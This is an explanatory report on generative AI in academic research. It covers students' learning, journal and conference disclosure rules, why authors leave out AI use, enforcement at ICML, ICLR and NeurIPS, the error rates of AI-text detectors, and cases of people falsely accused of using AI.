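The remaining objection is that people who hand their work to AI may never learn to do it themselves. Castellacci and colleagues point out that doctoral students learn to write by writing and to code by finding their own mistakes. An LLM can take over the reading, analysis and argument that make up most of a student's training. Calculators, which some people cite as a tool that did not destroy mathematical reasoning, take over only a narrow procedure.

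The evidence suggests that how students use AI matters more than whether they use it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025) in which people learned to program with or without an LLM. On average, access to the LLM made no difference to how much they learned. Those who had it write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

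If a student learns less by relying on AI, that gives readers little reason to doubt the student's current paper, which an experienced supervisor may have checked. It gives them more reason to worry about papers the student later writes or reviews without a supervisor. Castellacci and colleagues argue that neither disclosure nor a ban solves this, and that students need guidance on how to use AI. A student who discloses that an LLM did the statistics is being honest and lets the supervisor know what to ask about, but still needs to learn statistics.

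## What must researchers disclose, and why do so many stay silent?

Most leading journals now require authors to state how they used AI, but very few published papers contain such a statement. Many authors use AI only to correct their English and don't think that is worth reporting. Others expect disclosure to harm them more than silence would, and they may well be right where nobody checks.

### What the rules ask for

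*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified 5,114 leading journals by their AI policies. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. The study found no policy at the other 1,529. By October, the number requiring disclosure had grown by nearly 800.

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the rules of 11 major publishers, all of which refuse to list AI as an author. These publishers typically let authors correct grammar and style with AI without mentioning it, but want them to report AI-generated text, code, tables and figures. An author who has used an LLM to rewrite a clumsy paragraph may not know whether the result counts as a style correction or as AI-generated text.

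The rules are no clearer in computer science, the field that builds these tools. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Most of the 35 borrowed from the policies of four professional societies, and those policies have changed only slightly since early 2023. Two of the societies want authors to disclose any use of AI but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four specifies which details a disclosure should contain.

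Disclosure rules differ even among machine-learning conferences. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to describe any LLM that was an important part of their method. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any LLM use, and for 2027 it made a disclosure section mandatory. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 12 tasks that authors must report if AI helped with them, including generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, writing proofs, implementing methods, translating and interpreting results. For another 16 tasks, such as searching the literature, drafting parts of the paper and improving its readability, it only recommends disclosure.

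In ICLR's example statement, the authors name the required tasks they used AI for and those they did not, explain how they checked the AI's work, and take responsibility for the paper. If an LLM introduces a substantial falsehood or plagiarism, ICLR treats that as the authors' ethics violation and may reject the paper without full review (*desk rejection*).

Even this list is ambiguous. Authors must report using AI to implement a method but need not report using it to write code, and in machine learning, implementing a method mostly means writing code.

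### What readers want to know and what authors tell them

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it was to disclose AI use for each of 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. Respondents thought disclosure most necessary for research design and least necessary for writing. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of it and checked the AI closely.

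Mohapatra and Pruthi then examined 13,867 real disclosure statements from 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. The table compares what respondents thought authors should disclose with what authors disclosed.

| Task | Necessity of disclosure (1 to 5) | ICLR statements mentioning it | EMNLP statements mentioning it |
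|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly reported using AI to polish their prose, the use respondents cared least about. Far more authors use AI for this than to generate synthetic data, so the pattern doesn't show that they hid other uses. The mismatch over responsibility is clearer, since 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98% of EMNLP statements and 77% of ICLR statements left this out. Authors are responsible for their papers whether or not they say so, so the omission may matter less than these percentages suggest.

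Some authors seem to have treated the statement as a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and an AI-text detector classified the statement as AI-generated. It covered everything respondents wanted, including responsibility, and described only help with language. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but readers can learn very little from it about any particular paper.

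The statements for ICLR 2027 look more informative. About three in five of those that Leysen and colleagues classified reported using AI for more than help with the text. In most, authors also took responsibility. The new task list and example probably helped, but AI had also become more capable, so authors had more to report. Some statements were still vague, including one that mentioned "data generation" without saying which data or what for.

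### Forty papers for every disclosure

Journal authors disclose much less. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Even then, they estimate, papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered papers with a disclosure by about 40 to 1.

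These signs come from word frequencies. Suppose the adjective "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts that people write and 6% of those that LLMs write. If it appears in 2% of a large batch of new abstracts, about a fifth of the batch is probably LLM-written, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. Sharma and colleagues used this method on individual ICLR papers. He and Bu combined the evidence from all the adjectives, but estimated only the LLM-written share of a whole group. Their ratio of 40 to 1 implies that this share was about 17% in early 2025.

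Three other detection methods showed a similar rise, so the trend is fairly secure. It is less clear whether authors are being dishonest. Word frequencies don't show whether an LLM drafted a paper or only corrected its English, and many publishers don't ask authors to report corrections, so many of the 40 may have broken no rule. He and Bu also counted only statements in the methods section or acknowledgements, so they would have missed authors who told the editors in a cover letter or submission form.

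The figure is somewhat higher for submitted manuscripts. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 medical journals. The publisher, BMJ Group, has required disclosure since April 2024, according to the conference abstract *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. In surveys, 28% to 76% of researchers report using AI. Researchers who use AI may not use it on every manuscript, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

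He and Bu found little sign that journals' AI policies change what authors do. AI writing spread equally fast in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, so authors may have disclosed about as often where nobody required it. But He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied.

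### The reasons authors give

In June 2025, *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* (Linardon, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 158 eating disorder researchers, 110 of whom used AI for research. Of those users, 75 had never disclosed it. The most common reasons were that the use seemed too minor to report (60%) and that disclosure seemed unnecessary (56%). Fewer were unsure how or where to disclose (19%) or worried about how others would see it (16%).

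Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for academics and has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI responsibly, thinks fear is the main reason researchers don't disclose their AI use. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026), he points out that a paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. His company receives more and more requests to remove traces of AI from texts. Staiman hears from people who attend his courses or pay his company, and they may be more worried than most researchers. But survey respondents may also prefer calling their AI use minor to admitting they were afraid.

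The two reasons can also combine. An author who considers her AI use trivial doesn't feel dishonest leaving it out, so even a small risk to her paper is enough to keep her silent. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. By that standard, a skilled statistician could have an LLM do the whole analysis without disclosing it.

Other authors don't think of what they did as AI use, or don't remember it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement. One professor said it would never cross her mind to declare help with language, then recalled that she had also used AI to come up with titles. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often misremembered, a week later, which ideas and sentences were their own.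 Most authors write their statements at submission, months after some of the work.

Minor use and forgetfulness do not explain every case, because some researchers use AI to write a whole section of a paper without disclosing it, and few publishers would consider that minor. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports that in a 2025 *Nature* survey of about 5,000 researchers, 17% of mid-career respondents said they had done this and another 47% said they would be willing to.

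People may also overestimate their own openness. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a Springer Nature survey of more than 1,000 researchers, in which 70% of respondents in medicine said they always disclose AI use. If that were true of authors at the BMJ journals, a disclosure rate of 5.7% would mean that at most about 8% of manuscripts involved AI, far below what surveys suggest.

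### When hiding pays

An author who has used AI can disclose it and accept some loss of reputation, D. Or she can hide it and risk a larger loss, E, if someone finds out. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding costs her p × E on average. She does better by hiding when p × E is less than D, or

p < D/E

Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it, so the same is probably true for researchers. If a researcher lost a hypothetical 18 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, hiding AI use would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 60%.

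Suppose the chance of being caught is only 10%. A researcher who hides AI use then loses 3 points on average, while one who discloses it loses 18. To make disclosure the better choice, a journal would have to raise the penalty for exposure above 180 points, get the loss from disclosure below 3, or catch far more of the people who hide it. A penalty that large would also fall on anyone wrongly accused.

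Some authors disclose anyway because they would feel guilty about deceiving their readers. If that guilt is as bad for an author as losing 20 points, hiding her AI use is as bad as losing 23, so she discloses. An author who thinks of her AI use as only proofreading may feel no guilt and hide it. Rules that rely on conscience therefore place the burden of disclosure mainly on the most scrupulous authors.

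Authors decide whether to disclose AI use based on the penalties they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. The AI reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested did not significantly penalise AI help with writing, code or research, so authors may lose less than they fear by reporting it. But nobody has run the same test on human reviewers, so editors cannot yet promise authors that disclosure won't hurt them.

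### Why volunteers cannot solve the problem

If honest authors lose by disclosing and everyone else gains from knowing, too few will disclose. Castellacci and colleagues compare this to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars withdraw because that price is too low, which lowers the average quality and then the price, a process economists call *adverse selection*.

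Something similar could happen in research. In a hypothetical example, a hiring committee would give a candidate 100 points for a data analysis she did herself and 60 for one she left to AI, because the first is better evidence of her ability. Doing the analysis herself takes effort worth 30 points. If the committee can tell the two apart, she is left with 100 − 30 = 70 by doing the work, which beats 60. If it can't, and half the candidates use AI, it gives everyone the average, 80. She then gets 50 after effort by doing the work and 80 by using AI, so she switches. Once everyone has switched, the committee gives everyone 60, and the people who would have done their own analysis are worse off than when the committee could tell the difference and they were left with 70.

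Those people could try to stand out by declaring that they used no AI. But an AI user can write the same sentence, and the committee can't tell who is lying. Castellacci and colleagues therefore want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. The BMJ journals already make disclosure mandatory, and their disclosure rate suggests that this does little without verification. Yet Castellacci and colleagues doubt that any mandate will produce truthful statements while readers think less of papers that disclose AI.

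The argument depends on the committee having a good reason to give AI-assisted work fewer points. If it only wants a correct analysis, it can give both candidates the same score, and neither has a reason to hide using AI.

### Proposals for better statements

Several proposals would make disclosure clearer or easier. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest setting rules for each task based on how necessary researchers think disclosure is. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only three of their 21 tasks would require it: generating synthetic data, developing theory and proposing hypotheses. Researchers would not have to disclose using AI to correct their grammar.

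A critic named Glynn, quoted by Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, instead thinks publishers should stop excusing "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. Requiring authors to report all AI use would remove that excuse, but it would also produce thousands more statements about grammar help, the use readers care least about.

Castellacci and colleagues propose that researchers report AI use at each stage of their work, in more detail where an error would do more damage. They define risk as the chance that an error goes unnoticed multiplied by the harm it does once it enters the literature. Language editing scores low because researchers can see a bad sentence and it does little harm. Code and statistical analysis score high because an error may stay hidden until someone repeats the work. Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents, however, put code near the middle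 of the scale. A journal that followed their opinions would require too little disclosure for some of the work in which readers are least able to find errors.

Standard forms help authors who don't know what to write. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, a form with questions about six kinds of AI use that turns the answers into a statement. They had 31 authors write a statement for one of their own papers, first unaided and then with DAISY. Out of six expected items, such as the tool's name and where in the paper the authors used it, the average statement covered 1.9 without DAISY and 4.4 with it. Authors felt no less comfortable about submitting the fuller version. Everyone used DAISY second, so some of the improvement may have come from having already thought about what to disclose. A form also can't ensure that authors tell the truth, and the statement in the 95 ICLR papers would have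 scored well for completeness.

Some researchers want authors to attach every prompt and every AI response to the paper as proof. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, object that anyone trying to pass off an LLM's paper as their own would just deny using AI. A careful author might need hours to collect hundreds of prompts from several models. In the calculation above, the rule would raise D for honest authors and leave p almost unchanged. Authors might also stop asking an LLM naive or speculative questions if reviewers would read them. Earp and colleagues would require prompts only where readers need them to assess the research, for example when an LLM analysed the data.

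They do want a declaration in every paper, including those whose authors used no AI. This could encourage disclosure, because authors who now stay silent about using AI would have to lie to hide it, and more of them would object to lying than to staying silent. Having an AI section would also no longer make an author stand out, since every paper would have one. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that journals could hide statements about language help from reviewers, since these can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker.

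Castellacci and colleagues hope that disclosure will eventually become a mark of good research. They cite clinical trials, where researchers at first resisted registering their plans in advance because it seemed to imply distrust. Over about a decade, registration became a sign of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it. But anyone can compare a published trial with its registered plan, whereas AI use often leaves no record readers can check.

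### What an honest statement leaves out

Earp and colleagues discuss an academic, first identified by the researcher Graham Kendall, who published several articles on seemingly unrelated topics. The academic acknowledged that ChatGPT had "partially generated" them and that he had edited the text. This disclosure arguably satisfies current rules, but readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT wrote 1% of an article or nearly all of it.

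A more detailed statement would answer that question but, as Mirończuk objects, readers still would not know whether the author had used sound judgement and could defend the claims. As AI systems take over whole projects, readers will learn even less from a list of the stages at which authors used them.

Mirończuk would rather use the categories on disclosure forms to guide researchers before they start work. A researcher about to have an LLM write code would ask whether she could explain the procedure, and one about to let it choose a method would ask whether she could justify the choice to a reviewer. Where journals want a declaration about responsibility, authors could confirm that they had followed practices their field considers sound. Mirończuk concedes that a dishonest author could make the same statement.

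A better test is to question the author in person, without AI, as examiners do when a student defends a thesis. Mirończuk suggests this as one option but notes that nobody has yet tested how well it works or whether it is fair. It would suit doctoral examiners and hiring committees. ICLR received more than 19,000 papers for 2026 and could not interview every author, but it could pick a small random sample of papers and question their authors, which would give all authors a reason to understand what they submit.

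## Can a community tell who used AI, and what happens to those it accuses?

Three of the largest machine-learning conferences searched what people submitted for their 2026 meetings for traces of AI, and together they rejected more than 675 papers. Some of the people they punished had clearly broken a rule they had agreed to. Elsewhere, editors and teachers have accused people who used no AI. How much to trust an accusation depends on the kind of evidence behind it and on how common the forbidden use is.

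### A ban that reviewers had accepted

The best-documented case concerns reviewers rather than authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. The organisers surveyed past reviewers about the rules for 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. Only 74 people responded, but either rule alone would evidently have annoyed many volunteers, so the organisers adopted both.

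ICML's Policy A prohibited reviewers from using LLMs at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper, as long as any of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it too. They did so for 29% of papers in the main track.

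Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and the organisers say nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, the ban. The reviewers under the ban had therefore either asked for it or said they would accept it.

To enforce the ban, the organisers gave reviewers specially marked copies of the papers. If a reviewer had an LLM process a marked copy, a trace could appear in the review. A person then checked every review that contained the trace. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000. Their estimate was this low because they looked for a trace from the marked copy instead of judging whether a review sounded like AI.

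*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers wrote 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from its reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the trace.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, authors who had to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected co-authors, whether or not they knew what the reviewer had done. Some of the papers the flagged reviewers had been judging needed new reviewers partway through the process.

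The organisers punished the reviewers for breaking an agreement and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some reviewers wrote to them to accept responsibility.

### What the ban changed

If LLMs made reviewers too generous, too harsh or too easily fooled, a ban might change which papers a conference accepts. ICML tested this in a randomised trial, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Authors had agreed to have 16,877 papers reviewed either with or without the ban. The organisers chose 1,686 of these at random to be reviewed under the ban. They accepted 27.0% of that group and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale of 1 to 6.

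The trial's organisers also took reviewers who were happy with either policy and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, but the senior researchers overseeing the process rated them better in only one of the two comparisons.

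Many reviewers ignored their assigned policy, but not enough to explain the result. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% in the other group. The ban reduced LLM use, but by much less than its wording would suggest.

An anonymous survey after the conference had similar results. Of its 1,486 respondents, 732 were reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, and 165 of those (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they had been unsure where the limits were.

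ICML did not send the survey to reviewers it had caught, so the 22.5% had all escaped detection. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If the survey is representative, roughly 2,400 of them used an LLM without being caught, and the organisers caught about one in six violators. It may not be representative, because most reviewers did not answer and those with reviewing awards were more likely to respond. Adjusting for the awards made little difference, but reviewers who had broken the rule may also have been less willing to respond.

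The trial weakens the argument that conferences need a ban to keep LLMs from distorting their decisions, but it does not show that LLMs have no effect on individual papers. If LLMs led reviewers to accept 50 papers they would otherwise have rejected, and to reject 50 they would have accepted, the acceptance rate would stay the same. The trial could also have missed a difference of one or two percentage points, given the size of the smaller group. And it measured the effect of allowing LLMs, which must be smaller than the effect of using them if many reviewers ignored the ban.

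A ban can have other purposes. ICML wanted to keep human judgement central to reviewing and to respect authors who did not want their work fed to an LLM. Those authors have reason to object even if the LLM would have given their paper the same score as a human reviewer. Many reviewers who avoided LLMs felt similarly. One said in the survey that peer review "is the responsibility of peers, and not machines".

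ICML could not fully keep its promise to these authors. Each paper received about four reviews. If each reviewer under the ban had an independent 22.5% chance of using an LLM, 64% of the papers would have had at least one reviewer who did. The share may be lower for authors who insisted on the ban, because Pangram classified more reviews as human-written when the reviewer had actively preferred the ban.

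A complete ban is easier to enforce than a partial one. The organisers also ran their test on reviews under the permissive policy and found the trace in 2.9% of them, about twice the rate under the ban. They took no action, because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and the organisers could not tell from the trace what the reviewers had asked it to do.

When asked what ICML should do if reviewers would not fully comply, a few survey respondents changed their preferred policy, in opposite directions. Some now wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought unenforceable restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

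### Why a good detector still accuses innocent people

ICML could mark the papers because it handed them out. A journal checking whether an author used AI receives only the finished text, and often uses an AI-text detector. Even a good detector can lead to many false accusations.

Imagine a detector that catches 80% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. A conference uses it to screen 50,000 reviews.

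| | If 10% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 5,000 | 500 |
| AI-written reviews flagged | 4,000 | 400 |
| Human-written reviews | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Human-written reviews flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 10% | 55% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and it wrongly flags a similar number of people. But when only 1% of the reviews are AI-written, there are far fewer guilty reviewers to catch, so more than half of those it flags are innocent. Flags are therefore least reliable at conferences where most reviewers follow the rules, and a ban that reduces AI use makes each new flag less reliable.

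The organisers cannot calculate the figures in the right column from the detector's results, because they don't know how many reviews are AI-written. The detector would flag 4,450 reviews in the first case and 895 in the second. They could estimate the number of AI-written reviews from those totals only if they knew the detector's error rates on their own reviewers' writing, which depend on how those reviewers write.

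*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of five AI detectors. The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without an LLM. They had LLMs polish those reviews, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers, for a total of 50,156 reviews.

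The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did well on reviews written entirely by AI or entirely by humans. Pangram identified 98.3% of the AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones as AI. GPTZero identified 95.8% of the AI-generated reviews and flagged 1% of the human ones. The true error rates may be higher, because the old reviews are public and the companies could have trained their detectors on them. The best of the three free detectors caught only about 70% of the AI-generated reviews in the harder tests.

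But when an LLM had only polished a human-written review, Pangram classified the review as AI-generated 3.1% of the time, and GPTZero 3.4%. Many conferences, including ICML under its permissive policy, allow such polishing. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, all of them polished, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

The rate of false flags also depended on which LLM polished the review. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.3% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 9.2% of those polished by Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. A reviewer who used Qwen would therefore be about seven times as likely to face an accusation as one who used GPT-5, even if both followed the same rule equally carefully.

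Suppose that 10% of the 50,000 reviews in the earlier example are AI-written, 40% are human-written but polished, and half are purely human. A detector with Pangram's error rates would flag about 4,900 AI-written reviews and 620 polished ones. About one accusation in nine would be false, even though the detector made no mistakes on purely human text.

Some cases are hard to call true or false. When LLMs expanded human reviewers' main points into full reviews, Pangram labelled more than 90% of them "AI" instead of "mixed", although people had made the judgements. LLMs also sometimes added new points when asked only to polish, so a reviewer could unintentionally break a polishing-only rule. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt a widely reported estimate by Pangram's makers that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Some of those reviews probably contained substantial human work.

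### From a flag to a punishment

ICLR faced complaints about both papers and reviews in November 2025. The Decoder reported in *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* that authors were withdrawing their papers because they believed reviewers had left the reviewing to an LLM. Conferences usually worry instead that authors will deceive reviewers.

ICLR responded by announcing that it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, and papers with false claims or invented references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references could also have their own papers rejected. The organisers would use detectors to find suspicious cases, but would act only if an *area chair*, a senior researcher who oversees reviews, found concrete evidence.

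ICLR later reported that it ran two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews. If both classified a review as entirely LLM-generated, the organisers alerted the area chair, who considered this along with other signs of a poor review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in future years.

Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews and their errors were unrelated, both would flag only one in 10,000. But the detectors analyze the same text and may rely on similar features, so they probably share some errors.

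When checking papers, the organisers concentrated on references. Their software looked up each one but often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined every flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to have invented references and let the authors appeal. It rejected 779 papers (4% of submissions) without full review, including some for other kinds of violation.

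An invented reference is much better grounds for punishment than a detector's score. Anyone can look for the cited work, and the authors can answer the charge by producing it. The organisers also don't need to know whether an LLM was involved, because authors are responsible for a false reference however it got there. But this catches only careless users, since authors who had an LLM write the whole paper would pass if they checked the references.

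NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track required people to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. Its chairs used Pangram to check passages of about 100 words and calculated what share of each paper's passages it flagged. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the track's 969 submissions, or 18.4%, normally without appeal:

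- 77 papers had at least 90% of their passages flagged.
- 79 had at least 80% flagged and something else that raised suspicion, such as an author with another rejected paper.
- 22 had at least 50% flagged, and their authors had either said they used no AI or had not declared any use.

Another 123 papers, with 80% to 90% flagged, would also face rejection unless their authors could show that they had followed the rule. The authors had to provide a version history, identify the draft in which they had developed the content without AI, and show that the AI's edits had added nothing substantial. The chairs argued that authors who used AI heavily should keep records, because the research community should not have to tell responsible users from irresponsible ones.

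There is stronger reason to suspect these papers than a single flagged review, because many passages in each paper were flagged. When the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT existed, it flagged fewer than half the passages in each. Saha and colleagues think their results do not necessarily contradict the rejections. The reviews they tested were about as long as one passage that Pangram checks by default, and a polished paper is unlikely to have most of its passages wrongly flagged if the errors are independent.

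But they may not be independent, because if Pangram misclassifies one author's style as an LLM's, it may do so throughout the paper. The chairs tested permitted uses such as proofreading and translation on only ten short samples. Finding no errors in 159 papers is reassuring but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. Audits that the chairs mention put the rate below 0.1%.

The group of 22 is the most troubling, because the rule counts even an honest denial as further evidence of guilt. Suppose Pangram wrongly flagged 60% of the passages in two papers. One author had used AI for copy-editing and said so, and the other had truthfully said she used none. Under these thresholds, the first paper would go on to review and the second would be rejected. The chairs were presumably looking for liars, and most people who were flagged after denying AI use may well have been lying.

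### Who gets suspected

People also form suspicions without software, and they may suspect some groups more than others. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested this in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, with three experiments on 940 American adults in total. Participants read press releases attributed to invented freelance writers, whose names and photographs suggested different genders, races or nationalities. They said whether they thought AI had written each text, how good it was and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

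People wrote all the press releases in the study by Kadoma and colleagues, who then edited half of them to sound more like AI, with wordier sentences and rarer words. Participants wrongly thought AI had probably or definitely written the text in 35% to 42% of cases, depending on the group.

| Writer presented as | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|
| A man | 42.2% |
| A woman | 35.3% |
| White | 40.2% |
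| Black | 37.2% |
| East Asian | 42.0% |
| White American | 35.1% |

Each pair of rows comes from a separate experiment. Participants suspected men of using AI more than women, mainly when the text sounded like AI. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted this because people associate men with technology. The difference between Black and white writers was small enough to be due to chance.

The East Asian profiles represented people whom readers might assume to be non-native English speakers. Participants suspected these profiles more than those of white Americans. The difference was significant in a simple comparison but not once the analysis accounted for writing style, so the evidence that readers are more suspicious of presumed non-native writers is suggestive but weak.

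Participants gave writers they did not suspect of using AI a hiring score of around 75 out of 100, and those they strongly suspected around 40. The drop was about the same for every group. Suspicion may not have caused all of it, since a participant who disliked a press release may have blamed AI for it. Asking directly about AI also probably made participants more suspicious than they would be when reading an ordinary job application.

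If suspicion causes the whole drop, a group that readers suspect 7 percentage points more often would lose at most about 2.5 points on the hiring score, on average. That is a small disadvantage for the group, but a person whom readers wrongly suspect could lose 35 points.

Non-native writers face a clearer risk from detectors. Saha and colleagues found that detectors had similar error rates on LLM-translated and LLM-polished reviews, and people working in a second language have more reason to use both kinds of help. Suppose that 60% of non-native reviewers and 20% of native ones polish their reviews with an LLM, as the rules allow. If a detector wrongly flags 3.1% of polished reviews and no others, about 1.9% of the non-native reviewers and 0.6% of the native ones will be wrongly flagged, a threefold difference even though the detector's error rate on polished reviews is the same for both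 groups.

### Accused of using AI

Nobody knows how many people have been falsely accused of using AI, because most of the accused can't prove how they did their work. The documented cases mostly involve people who kept unusually good records or were willing to contest the accusation.

In late 2023, a reviewer dismissed a paper by the ecologist Lizzie Wolkovich and her colleagues as "obviously" the work of ChatGPT. The journal's editor said he did not know whether that was true but found the writing style unusual. In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot*, Wolkovich (2024) writes that she had not used ChatGPT for any of it. She began collecting the project's version history, which included notes such as "Another 25 mins of writing progress!", but then decided that she should not have to prove she was not a chatbot.

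The journal invited Wolkovich to resubmit and suggested phrases she might change to sound less like ChatGPT, including "the tyranny of terroir". It allowed authors to use ChatGPT as long as they declared it. The reviewer apparently saw nothing wrong with such help, but Wolkovich had declared none, so she took the remark as an accusation of fraud. She pointed out that scientists would need more evidence before accusing a colleague of inventing data.

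A history professor at Adelphi University in New York suspected that AI had written an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student, after the detector Turnitin gave it a score of 100%. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that the university's report on the violation did not include an explanation of how the software had reached that score. Newby, who is autistic, said his only help came from tutors in a university programme for students on the spectrum. He received a zero, and a second offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

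Adelphi University rejected Newby's appeal, and he sued in July 2025. In January 2026, Newsday reports, a state judge found the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear his record. According to the law firm LCW, Adelphi had not followed its own procedures, and the administrator who made the original finding had also decided the appeal. Newby was cleared largely because his family could hire a lawyer. Other universities could avoid Adelphi's procedural mistakes and still punish students based on a detector's score.

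Being accused of using AI changed how one lecturer thinks about his own students. David Mingay, a visiting lecturer at a college in the Maldives, had regularly reported students he suspected of using AI. Then he and a colleague submitted a paper to an education journal, with a statement that they had used no AI. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) recounts that the editor told them a detector had classified the paper as mostly AI-written and that they must rewrite it. The editor also called the paper by the title of an unrelated study, so he may have checked the wrong paper.

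The detector's report flagged "unusually high fluency, uniformity, and consistency". Before LLMs, an editor would have taken those qualities as signs of a careful author. Mingay replied that his school had beaten pupils who did not write fluently. He also showed the editor a ChatGPT assessment that the paper was too messy to be AI-written, though that is no better as evidence than the detector's report. The editor rejected the paper outright.

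Mingay worries that authors will start writing worse to avoid suspicion, and that the burden will fall on people who write in a second language. He now doubts that he can recognise AI-written essays. A student he was about to report might have had help that was allowed because of a disability, or might have learned to write well. He thinks it may be better to set assignments that AI cannot help with.

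## How have communities that accept work from strangers changed their rules of entry?

A university that suspects a student of using AI can ask her how she wrote her essay, but communities that accept work from strangers often know nothing about the contributor. Someone with the right expertise, often an unpaid volunteer, has to check the contribution itself. LLMs have greatly reduced the effort of producing a contribution, but checking one carefully takes nearly as long as before.

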